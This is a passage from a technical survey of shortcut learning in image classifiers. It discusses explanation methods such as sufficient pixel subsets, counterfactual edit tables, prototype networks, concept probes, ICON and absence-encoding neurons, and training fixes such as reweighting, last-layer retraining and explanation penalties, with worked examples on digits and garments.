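using Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from a network's late feature maps. For Kernel SHAP they grouped the pixels into 49 squares.

The object share was lower after training on realistic backgrounds in 15 of 18 comparisons, but the differences were mostly small. With a fixed frontal camera, the share for the largest network under Kernel SHAP fell from 0.659 to 0.633. Across all networks and camera settings, the reductions ranged from 0.005 to 0.026 for Kernel SHAP and reached 0.128 for Grad-CAM.

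Higher attribution to the background didn't coincide with poor accuracy. In that frontal setting, the largest network scored 99.89% on signs in their usual places and 99.80% on signs in random ones. When trained on random backgrounds, it scored 99.88% and 99.83%. The network that used the background more was slightly more accurate where the background was informative and slightly less accurate where it wasn't. With accuracies this high, shortcuts could do little harm on these datasets, so the results can't show how well the object share would indicate a serious one.

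Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the backgrounds. When the researchers trained networks on only round, only triangular or only rectangular signs, the object share rose by 0.03 to 0.08. In their explanation, a network that has to tell a triangle from a circle needs the border between sign and background, and part of the attribution for that border falls outside the sign. The single-shape tasks also had 25 classes instead of 82, which may account for some of the change. Still, the explanation fits clothing images, where the blank area has the outline of the garment. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't a fault in itself and that its causes need investigating.

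### How few pixels are enough

Instead of giving every pixel a score, one can look for a small set of pixels that is enough for the prediction. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S for which

f(x with all pixels outside S masked) ≥ τ,

where f is now the probability of the predicted class and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. To find one, a program starts from the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least. The choice of mask matters here too. On a digit with a black mask, the empty centre of a 0 would be among the first pixels to go, because covering it changes nothing.

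Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied this to CIFAR-10 in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They kept 5% of each photograph's pixels (about 51 of 1,024) and replaced the rest with the average value. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
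| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

To a person, the selected pixels look like scattered dots. Four people who tried to name the object in 100 such images were right 19.2% of the time. The paper calls it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. Overfitting can't explain this, because networks trained on the dots alone also did well on the dots from new images.

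That last result may have another explanation. The program uses the first network's prediction for the whole image when selecting pixels, so the positions of the dots may encode that prediction, and a second network could learn to decode it. This is consistent with the result that a ResNet-18 trained separately on full images classified only 25.8% of the dot images correctly. Carter and colleagues instead interpret this low accuracy as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different predictive patterns and that each network learns to use different ones.

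A sufficient subset also doesn't show that the network ignores the other pixels, because one image can contain several such subsets, and which one is found depends on the search. On ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based search and found the subsets concentrated along the borders, for example on the plate and table around a pizza. They take this as evidence that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search had not done so in the same way, so the search may have caused part of the pattern. The network was still at least 90% confident when given only these border pixels, without the pizza.

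On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets on average than correctly classified ones, so wrong predictions tended to rest on less of the image. This held for all three networks at every threshold they tried, and also for images with added noise or blur. One would expect the opposite, because the networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, so fewer pixels could be removed before the probability dropped below the threshold. Carter and colleagues suspect that such small patterns cause some of the errors, though an image that is hard to recognise could produce both a small subset and a wrong label. A small subset may be a useful warning about a prediction, but the difference in averages doesn't show how many correct predictions also have small subsets.

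## Edited images, prototypes and concepts as explanations

Attribution maps and sufficient pixels show where a cue is in an image but not what it is. If a map highlights the area behind a digit, the network may be responding to that area's colour, texture or outline, and the highlighted pixels could be the same in each case. Three other kinds of explanation can identify the cue. Counterfactual images show which change to an image changes the prediction. Prototype networks compare an image with learned examples that a person can look at. Concept methods check whether a network's hidden layers represent a property that a person has defined, such as "round" or "striped".

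### Counting the edits that change a label

One counterfactual image explains one prediction. To find habits that hold across a dataset, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, count the results of many edits:

1. A segmentation program divides each image into regions and names them, for example "rock" or "sky".
2. A second program edits one region by blurring it, shifting its colour or painting something else over it.
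3. The classifier labels the edited image.
4. If the label differs from the original prediction, the region's name gets one count.

In symbols, the count for a name l is

CoF(l) = number of regions named l, over all images, whose edit changes the predicted class.

Hinns and Martens first tried this on MNIST digits with a planted shortcut. They painted every completely black pixel in a colour specific to the digit. A simple convolutional network soon reached almost 100% accuracy on training and test images. They then changed each background to the next digit's colour. The resulting table lists "background" at 100% for all ten classes. An attribution map might have shown that the network used the background, but not that it used the colour.

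The 100% figure is ambiguous because the table doesn't state its denominator. It probably means that every background change flipped the label, which is plausible with such a perfect shortcut. But in some of the paper's other tables, a frequency is a region's share of all the label changes found. Each image here had only one region to edit, so under that definition the region would get 100% even if most images kept their labels.

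Hinns and Martens tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs of rowing boats. They used an image generator to paint grass over the water. This changed the model's label for 68.8% of the regions named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". In one example, the model's label changed from rowing boat to "tub".

They also trained a network to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs, or about 5% of all images. Removing a watermark changed the label in 24.5% of the cases where the program had detected one, the highest rate for any kind of region. These changes occurred in only 1.2% of all training images, a smaller share than for trees, grass and four other kinds of region. A rare shortcut therefore stands out only if the table adjusts for how often each kind of region occurs.

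Even then, the watermark ranked only slightly above banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%), so an analyst who didn't know it had been planted would have had little reason to single it out. Hinns and Martens had also told the segmentation program to look for watermarks. Without that instruction, the analyst might not have had a row for them. The rates aren't strictly comparable either, because Hinns and Martens painted over the watermarks but blurred the other regions.

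The network could still have relied substantially on the watermark despite the low rate. In the logistic regression with two perfect cues, deleting the shortcut would remove 90% of the score, but the remaining 10% would still have the right sign, so a frequency table would record no change. Similarly, a horse photograph without its watermark still contains a horse, which may be enough to keep the label the same. Pasting the watermark onto zebras, or recording the change in score instead of only the label, would be a more sensitive test.

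A third dataset, which shows people performing six actions, offers some outside confirmation. All the climbing photographs in its training set have rock walls in the background. Blurring regions named "rock" produced 46.2% of the label changes for climbing, compared with 11.7% for trees. In the test set, the climbers are on indoor walls, and the settings of other actions differ too. Accuracy fell from 99.43% on the training images to 21.41% on the test set, which is close to guessing among six classes. The network may therefore also have memorised its training images, so the drop can't be attributed to backgrounds alone.

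### Edits that change too much

Hinns and Martens argue that their counterfactuals are always correct, because the classifier gives the edited image a different label. But the changed label doesn't show which part of the edit mattered. In one boat photograph, the generator replaced the water with grass, but it also altered the faces of the people on board and wrote text over the grass. A useful control would be to have the same generator repaint the water as water. If that changed many labels too, the grass would not be the main reason for the changes.

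Other methods don't need named regions. They search for the image closest to the original that gets a different label and still looks realistic:

minimise distance(x, x′), where x′ is a realistic image and the classifier gives it another class.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the smallest edit that changes a classifier's prediction may be an adversarial perturbation, which exploits a local quirk of the classifier and reveals little about its usual behaviour. They want an edit to follow the classifier's main tendencies, to change few recognisable features, and to come with alternatives that change different features.

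The test used artificial images of a grey square on a grey background. The square's brightness was the intended feature, but the background's brightness was correlated with it in training and covered more pixels, so a ResNet-18 learned to use the background. A good counterfactual should therefore change the background. The table compares SCE, the paper's own method, with three existing methods.

| Method | Images whose label changed | Changes that also worked on a copy of the network | Background changes, relative to the expected rate |
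|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 37% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 37% | 7% |
| SCE | 100% | 96% | 104% |

The copy was trained to imitate the original network from different starting weights, so an edit that changes only the original's prediction is probably adversarial. The older methods usually failed to change the label, and when they succeeded, they mostly left the background unchanged. Someone who relied on them could have concluded that the background didn't matter.

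SCE trains a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so that the search follows broad trends instead of local irregularities. A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in steps, keeps the result realistic. SCE also restores pixels that don't need to change and prevents a second search from repeating the first edit. Without the smoothing, only 2% of the labels changed, and an edit that leaves the label unchanged is a failure by any measure. However, Bender and colleagues designed both the method and most of the measures, which favours SCE.

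Producing two different edits can help reveal a shortcut. For a classifier of blond hair, some edits changed the hair colour and others changed features that make a face look male or female, which suggests a gender shortcut. The method requires many passes through a diffusion model for every image, as well as training the smoothed imitation.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that an edited image may reflect the classifier, the kinds of image the generator tends to produce, or a flaw in the search, and it proposes a method without a generator. Weng, Pegios and colleagues use a generator to add or remove a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in images for diagnosing heart disease, with a mask to limit where it can change the image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) argues that changing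 the suspected variable can expose a shortcut even when every available test image has the same bias. But it adds that this depends on strong causal assumptions, which real data probably violate.

### Comparing an image with learned examples

The network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* has its explanation built in. An encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a list z of 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each another list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from z to each one:

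d(j) = [z(1) − p(j,1)]² + [z(2) − p(j,2)]² + … + [z(40) − p(j,40)]².

Each class's score is a weighted sum of the 15 distances. A decoder can turn any list of 40 numbers back into an image, so people can see what the prototypes look like.

Training minimises the sum of four terms. The first two are the cross-entropy loss and the error in redrawing the training images. The third is the distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, which keeps the prototypes realistic. The fourth is the distance from each training image to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the whole dataset.

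In the network for MNIST, a prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0 and 4.32 for class 1. A prototype that looks like a 1 has weights of 0.52 and −24.16. Suppose an image is at a distance of 0.1 from the first and 1.5 from the second. From these two prototypes alone, the scores are

score(0) = −25.66 × 0.1 + 0.52 × 1.5 ≈ −1.8,

score(1) = 4.32 × 0.1 − 24.16 × 1.5 ≈ −35.8.

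The network predicts 0 mainly because the image is so far from the typical 1. This design scored 99.22% on the digits, almost the same as the 99.23% scored by an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity.

One of the three prototypes that look like a 6 has a weight of −11.12 for class 6 and −5.52 for class 0, so resembling this 6 also counts in favour of 0. The round loop that both digits share might be the reason, but the prototype also has a slant, a stroke width and a stem, and the weight doesn't show which of these features matters. The other two sixes also have loops, but their weights for class 0 are close to zero.

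The design's 89.95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% for comparable ordinary networks. The paper infers that outline matters more than fine detail in this dataset because the prototypes show so little detail. Similarly, when the network classified pictures of cars by viewing angle, its prototypes all came out in one average colour, which the paper takes as a sign that colour was unimportant.

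Both conclusions may be right, but the redrawing may also have blurred useful detail. The redrawing error is a sum over pixels, so leaving out a collar that covers ten pixels adds much less error than misplacing a sleeve that covers sixty. If some shirts have stripes and others don't, a blurred average also gives a smaller error than a wrong guess about the stripes. The classification uses the 40 numbers rather than the drawing, and those numbers might contain detail that the decoder fails to draw.

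A better test would erase stripes, collars and buttons from the test images, leave the outlines intact, and measure how much accuracy falls. Average accuracy could hide part of the effect, because these details could matter a lot for coats and pullovers but hardly at all for trousers.

Later networks compare parts of images instead of whole images. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how one of them, ProtoPNet, slides each prototype over the output of its convolutional layers and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score. Each prototype is identical to the hidden representation of a patch in a training image, so a person can look at that patch. Patch prototypes could separate a loop from a stem better than whole-digit prototypes can.

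*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) argues that two patches can be close in a hidden layer without looking alike to a person. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reports people's judgements of 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching patches, and shows a pair that the network treats as similar although the two look very different. Even when a match looks right, the shared property may be unclear. To test whether a similarity score reflects colour or shape, *This looks like what?* (2025) suggests changing the colour of the input and checking whether the prototype still responds, which again relies on edited images.

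### Finding "round" in a hidden layer

With concept methods, a person chooses the property first. The probes that detected circles in digit networks are an example. From the outputs z of one hidden layer, a linear probe for "round" learns a direction v and a constant b so that

v · z + b > 0 for round shapes, and v · z + b < 0 for the others.

The product v · z is the sum of the hidden outputs, each multiplied by its weight in v. The same procedure works for "striped", using striped and plain garments as examples.

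Even labelling the examples can be difficult. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a watermark is either present or absent, but background colour and object size have no natural yes-or-no labels. Roundness is similar, since a 0 with a small gap could be labelled round or not round.

A larger problem, as with the circles, is that the network may not use what the probe finds. Suppose a hidden layer has two outputs, h₁ for curved strokes and h₂ for stripes, and that the score for class 0 is

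score = 2h₁ + 0 × h₂.

A probe can detect stripes perfectly from h₂ even though changing h₂ never affects the score. Concept activation vectors are meant to reveal this by measuring how the score changes when the hidden outputs move along the probe's direction v. For the direction (0, 1), the change is correctly 0. But if most of the striped examples also had curved strokes, the probe might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead. The score would then rise by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per step, so stripes would appear to affect the score even though only curves do.

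Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) report in *Probing the Probes* that probes often make this kind of mistake. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50, each with 50 images containing the object and 50 without it. For "horse", for example, they then collected images without a horse that the probe classified as having one, and trained a second probe using these images as its examples of horses.

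The second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on average, despite being trained without any examples of its concept. The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. So 24 of the 31 percentage points above chance could be gained from things that merely accompany the object. The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". A probe for "round" that is 81% accurate could likewise be responding largely to an empty centre.

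### Separating correlated concepts

ICON, a method from August 2026, analyses all the concepts together. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, ask how much of the variation in a hidden layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct label. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of hidden outputs that vary together most strongly. The label counts as one of the concepts here.
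2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for another pair, stopping when a new one adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by weight. The first gets credit for all the variation it can explain, and each later one only for what it adds.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, and report the remainder as unexplained.

Suppose r measures how round a shape is, e measures how empty its centre is, and their correlation is 0.8. If a hidden unit's output is simply r, e analysed alone would appear to explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation in that output. If we leave the label aside, ICON correctly attributes 100% of the variation to r and none to e.

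If the output is r + e, then r and e matter equally. Either one alone explains 1.8² / 3.6 = 90% of the variation, so ICON gives 90% to whichever ranks first and 10% to the other. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that shared variation can't be attributed uniquely to one cue. They chose this rule because it reduces false alarms, but it can make a real second cue look minor.

ICON was tested on simulated images with 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the networks. Its error in the last hidden layer was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the true importances) to 1 (complete disagreement), compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with relevant ones, linear probes rated them 8 to 12 times as important as when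 there was no correlation. With ICON, they became at most 1.2 times as important.

To plant a shortcut in photographs of skin conditions, Rane and colleagues added the circular edge of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. Across these networks, the lens's share of the importance assigned by ICON at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then tested the network trained without the lens on images in which lens and melanoma were strongly correlated. In its last two layers, the lens's share was less than 1% according to ICON but up to 12% according to a linear probe. The early layers of this network contained information about the lens, but the later ones filtered it out. Following a concept through the layers can therefore help to distinguish information that is only present in a network from information that affects its prediction.

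ICON's results on brain scans are less certain because nobody knows the true importance of each concept. A network predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. The retraining is stronger evidence that the network relied on sex, because ICON only measures correlations.

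ICON also misses concepts that nobody supplied, and it assumes that hidden layers represent concepts linearly. Any variation in the output that the supplied concepts don't explain linearly is counted as unexplained. This was about 22% of the variation in a second brain-scan network, which predicted age. Including the label creates a further difficulty for roundness. In a set of only zeros and ones, where every 0 has a hole and no 1 does, "has a hole" and "is a 0" are the same variable, so no analysis of those images could show whether a hidden unit represents the hole or the digit.

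### Neurons that respond to absence

An empty centre is a missing thing, and methods that look for what is present can overlook it. In March 2026, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, gave a definition for such cases. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers its activation:

activation(image with the concept) < activation(same image without it).

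To become active when the concept is missing, the neuron needs a negative weight on the concept and a source of positive input, which can be a constant or another concept. The one-pixel score for "zero", 2 − 4x, has this form, with the constant 2 and a negative weight on ink in the centre. The 3 by 3 template does too, but its positive input comes from ink on either side of the centre, so one unit can combine part of a round shape with an empty centre.

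Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its second output was positive when no green pixel was present and negative otherwise. On images without green, integrated gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which supplied the positive input. To reveal that the output relied on the absence of green, the researchers computed attributions for the same output on images with a green pixel, and that pixel received a negative attribution.

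Gradient times input gives no credit to the empty centre of a 0, because the pixel value there is 0. On a 1, the centre is bright, so if the "zero" score is 2 − 4x, where x is the brightness of the centre pixel, the credit is 1 × (−4) = −4. A map of the "zero" score on other digits can therefore show that ink in the centre lowers that score.

To find out whether larger networks encode absences, Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches that lower each neuron's activation most. They then took the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation for three networks trained on ImageNet.

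| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

Random patches had a small effect, so most of the drop from the least activating patches comes from their content rather than the damage to the image. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed neurons that supported a similar breed. Similarly, ink in the centre of a digit might suppress a neuron for 0 because it is typical of an 8.

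Absence is easier to define for digits than for photographs. Earlier work on digits treated black pixels as absence, but Hesse and colleagues point out that black can be meaningful in a natural image. Removing an object from a photograph also requires replacing it with something else, which may introduce a new cue.

They add that counterfactual explanations generally can't show whether a network relies on a feature's presence or its absence. One such method correctly identified the green pixel as the decisive difference between two images, but not whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both. With only two classes, this distinction may not matter for the label, which depends on the difference between the scores. With ten digits, recording all the scores helps to draw the distinction. The network treats ink in the centre as evidence against 0 if the ink lowers the score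 for 0 relative to all the other digits, and as evidence for 8 if it raises the score for 8 relative to all the others.

### Telling "round" from "empty centre"

In ordinary zeros, the closed ring and the empty centre occur together, so every method needs images that separate them. Editing can produce these directly. For the 3 by 3 classifier, four versions are enough:

| Scores for "zero" | Empty centre | Filled centre |
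|---|---|---|
| Closed ring | 2 | 0 |
| Two unconnected bars | 2 | 0 |

Filling the centre lowers the score by 2 in both rows, while breaking the ring doesn't change it, so this classifier responds to the centre and not to whether the ring is closed. Counting changed labels would be less clear, because a score of 0 is on the boundary between classes.

For full-sized zeros, a researcher could put a dot in the centre, cut a gap in the ring, or do both. Control images would have the same amount of ink added or removed elsewhere. People still read a 0 with a dot in it as a 0, so the correct label wouldn't change. The test needs only a few runs of the network per digit, with no generator or labelled concepts. Hinns and Martens's program would need one change to treat the hole inside a 0 as a separate region, because it counts all pixels of the background colour as a single region.

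A prototype network is a poor fit for this question because it requires training a new network of a special design, which may rely on different features from the network being studied. Its whole-digit prototypes also show the ring and the empty centre together, so the researcher would still have to edit images to find out which one matters.

Probes and ICON could separate the two cues if the images included digits in which the cues occur separately, such as 8s and off-centre 1s. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images in the simulations, and a program could label digits by counting holes and measuring the brightness of the centre. The main risk is that a network may represent closure in a way that no linear method detects. Rane and colleagues also advise confirming any suspected concept with a separate test, so the edited zeros would be needed anyway. Concept methods are more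 useful for properties that are hard to edit, such as a person's sex in a brain scan.

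## Training a classifier to stop using a shortcut

Editing the centre of a zero can show that a network relies on it, but removing that reliance requires changing the network. Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by changing the training images, giving more weight to images where the shortcut fails, retraining only the last layer, and penalising the network when explanations of its predictions highlight the wrong pixels. All of these methods need some information about the shortcut or the intended feature. Explanation penalties often improve the explanations more than the network's behaviour.

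### Changing the training images

The most direct approach is to break the link between cue and label in the training data. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) did this with a version of Fashion-MNIST that contained decoy pixels. For every training image, it added one, three or five copies in which the decoy pixels had random values. With x′ for such a copy, training minimises the average of

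loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(x′), y),

where the label y stays the same because the garment does. The classifier's predictions improved.

In the logistic regression with two perfect cues, the shortcut weight gained 3 for every 1 that the intended weight gained at the start of training. Adding one copy of each image with a random sign on the shortcut reduces the 3 to 1.5, and adding five copies reduces it to 0.5. The shortcut weight still grows because the original images still contain the shortcut.

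### Giving rare groups more weight

Reweighting methods divide the images into groups by label and cue, such as "waterbird on land". Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. The simplest correction gives every group the same total weight in the loss. In the two-cue example with 5% exceptions, this reduces the shortcut weight's initial gain from 2.7 to 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and the shortcut weight stays at zero throughout training.

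Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, focuses on the group with the highest loss:

minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of loss(g).

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.05 on the ordinary 95% of images and 3 on the exceptions, while another has a loss of 0.3 on both. Ordinary training selects the first because its average loss is lower, about 0.2 against 0.3. Group DRO selects the second because its worst group loss is 0.3 instead of 3. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes the objective as a maximum over all mixtures of the groups, which equals the worst group loss because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

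This doesn't work by itself for networks that can memorise their training images. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a network with almost no average training loss also has almost none in its worst group, so minimising that group's loss barely changes the network. The group's high error rate appears only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early, both of which make memorising harder. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

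### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned the intended feature but given it too little weight in the final scores. In that case it should be enough to replace the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) calls this deep feature reweighting. It first trains a network on all the images in the ordinary way and then freezes everything except the last layer. With z(x) for the frozen layers' output, the second stage fits new weights W and biases b on a small set in which all groups are equally large:

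minimise over W and b: average of loss(W · z(x) + b, y).

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second stage as a logistic regression, which takes little computing time.

The method can only use information that reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes lose important attributes before that layer. They selected features from all layers for the new classifier, which significantly improved accuracy in the worst group on several benchmarks.

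A result on chest X-rays suggests that a network that relies on a shortcut has often still learned the intended feature. Patients with a collapsed lung frequently have a drainage tube, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) adjusted a trained network's scores as if disease were equally common with and without a tube. On the images where the shortcut misleads, the network's ability to rank diseased lungs above healthy ones rose from 0.23 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut had damaged the final classification step but not the features that step uses. Whether the intended feature survives probably depends on the network and the task, so this result doesn't settle the question for digits or clothing.

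### Penalising explanations

Someone who knows which pixels should be irrelevant can add a penalty for using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied such penalties to gradient maps. The general objective is

cross-entropy loss + λ × (attribution to pixels that should not matter),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training a classifier to stop using a shortcut can work on digits with obvious decoys. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) added a 4 by 4 decoy square to each corner of every MNIST image. A network trained without the squares reached 98.7% accuracy, while one trained with them reached 72.5%. After further training with feedback on only 189 images, the second network came within 1.7 points of the first.

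The penalty can also suppress useful pixels. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) placed each digit beside a coloured decoy that revealed the label, and swapped their positions at random. Penalising gradients reduced the decoy's contribution but also the digit's, probably because the penalty made the network's whole response too smooth. Another method, which trained the network to keep its output stable when the irrelevant pixels changed, preserved more of the digit's contribution but left some of the decoy's. Combining the two methods worked better than expected.

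### Garments with three planted shortcuts

In November 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues compared data changes with explanation penalties on the same images. They cut each Fashion-MNIST garment out along its outline, resized and rotated it at random, and placed it at a random position on a CIFAR-10 photograph. They then planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner,
- a type of background, so that one class of garment might usually appear in front of frogs,
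- a colour cast over the whole image.

The cue matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, depending on the version, and at the same rate in the in-distribution test. In the shifted test it matched in 10% of images, the rate expected from random assignment with ten classes. Each version had 20,000 training images and 5,000 images in each test. A further version had no planted cue.

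The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They added one of four terms to the ordinary loss, and all four use the garment's outline.

| Name | Added term | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy loss on the garment alone, with the rest of the image set to an average value | Correct answers without the background |
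| Uncertainty | Distance from equal class probabilities when a circle covers the garment | No confident answer without the garment |
| Invariance | Share of the attribution outside the garment | Attribution maps that avoid the background |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the garment's outline mask | Attribution maps shaped like the garment |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training images, while Invariance and Alignment act on a gradient map instead. A fifth version combines all four.

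Without any of these terms, stronger cues raised accuracy on the in-distribution test and lowered it on the shifted one, especially for the square and the colour cast. The Sufficiency term helped most, raising average accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for Invariance and Alignment. The gains were small when the cue was weak or absent, because there was little to correct. The transformer showed the same pattern but had less room to improve because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

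Even these gains may be slightly overstated. Dembinsky and colleagues trained each version with five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, so part of a small gain could be due to chance. Someone correcting a real classifier may not have a shifted test for choosing λ.

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a network relies on, so the researchers also tested the garment and the cue separately. The foreground-only images showed the garment on a plain background. The shortcut-only images showed the square, the photograph or the tint without a garment, always with the cue that belonged to the label. They then calculated

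foreground preference = accuracy on foreground-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images.

The uncorrected ResNet did better on the shortcut-only images when the shortcut was a coloured square, even if the square had matched the class only half the time in training. With backgrounds and colour casts, this happened mainly at higher match rates. Sufficiency most reliably made the network rely more on the garment, especially for squares and strong background cues. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on both kinds of image, which isn't evidence that a network relies more on the garment.

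### Why better maps did not mean better behaviour

The terms that improved the attribution maps were different from those that improved accuracy. Invariance and Alignment shifted as much as 14 percentage points of the attribution onto the garment, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. The maps became more plausible, but the networks' reliance on the shortcut changed much less.

A network can have a low gradient penalty and still use the shortcut. If the effect of a coloured square levels off before full brightness, like that of the pixel in the earlier example, the slope at full brightness is zero, and so is the penalty. The gradient map then looks right, although covering the square would still lower the score.

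Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. The differences between explanation methods support their view. Gradient-based maps, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, moved towards the garment more consistently than maps from methods that hide parts of the image (occlusion, LIME and SHAP). Training had targeted gradients, and the improvement transferred best to methods that measure nearly the same thing.

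Fidelity followed neither plausibility nor reliance. To measure it, the researchers deleted pixels in steps of 5%, once from the highest attribution downwards and once from the lowest upwards. With n steps, the score was

sum over i of (L(i) − M(i)) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³.

L(i) is 1 if the prediction stays the same after the lowest-ranked pixels are deleted up to step i, and 0 if it changes. M(i) is the same for the highest-ranked pixels. With a good map, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels leaves the prediction unchanged, while deleting the highest-ranked pixels quickly changes it. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the tenth has about a sixth of the weight of the first.

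When the square matched the class 95% of the time, the combined version raised accuracy on the shifted test, improved the foreground preference and moved the maps onto the garment, but fidelity fell. This is probably because the maps shifted towards the garment more than the network's reliance did. Before the correction, a map that highlighted the square could be highly faithful because the network used the square. Afterwards, the square still influenced the network, but the map left out some of that influence.

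Sufficiency reduced fidelity too. With the strongest background cue, it raised accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. This may be because Sufficiency trains the network on images with large areas set to the average, so the deletion test, which also fills pixels with the average, disturbs it less. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding noise to the pixels instead gave similar results. A high-fidelity map describes the network well, including any shortcut it uses.

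The colour cast was the hardest shortcut to remove because it covers the garment as well as the background. A coat under a green cast stays green when the background is removed, so a foreground-only image contains both the intended feature and the shortcut. A map that falls entirely on the coat is also ambiguous, since the network could be using the coat's outline or its tint. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive here, mainly because Sufficiency lost its advantage. Giving each training image a random new tint would target the shortcut more directly, but only someone who already suspected colour would think to do this.

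### Five corrections with very few exceptions

Most tests of correction methods use hundreds of images in which the shortcut fails. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five methods with far fewer. On four of their five image sets, 98% of the images in at least one class had the same cue value, and only 1,000 images were available for training and validation. This left eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They applied every method to the same ResNet-18 networks, which had already learned the shortcuts.

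Two of the methods were Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Two others start from a concept vector v, a direction in a hidden layer that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes this direction from the hidden output a and substitutes the average value for images without the cue. If v is (0, 1), the hidden output is (2, 5) and the average second value is 1, the corrected output is (2, 1). RR-ClArC leaves the hidden output alone and adds a penalty,

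λ × (slope of the score along v)²,

so that the network learns to ignore the cue.

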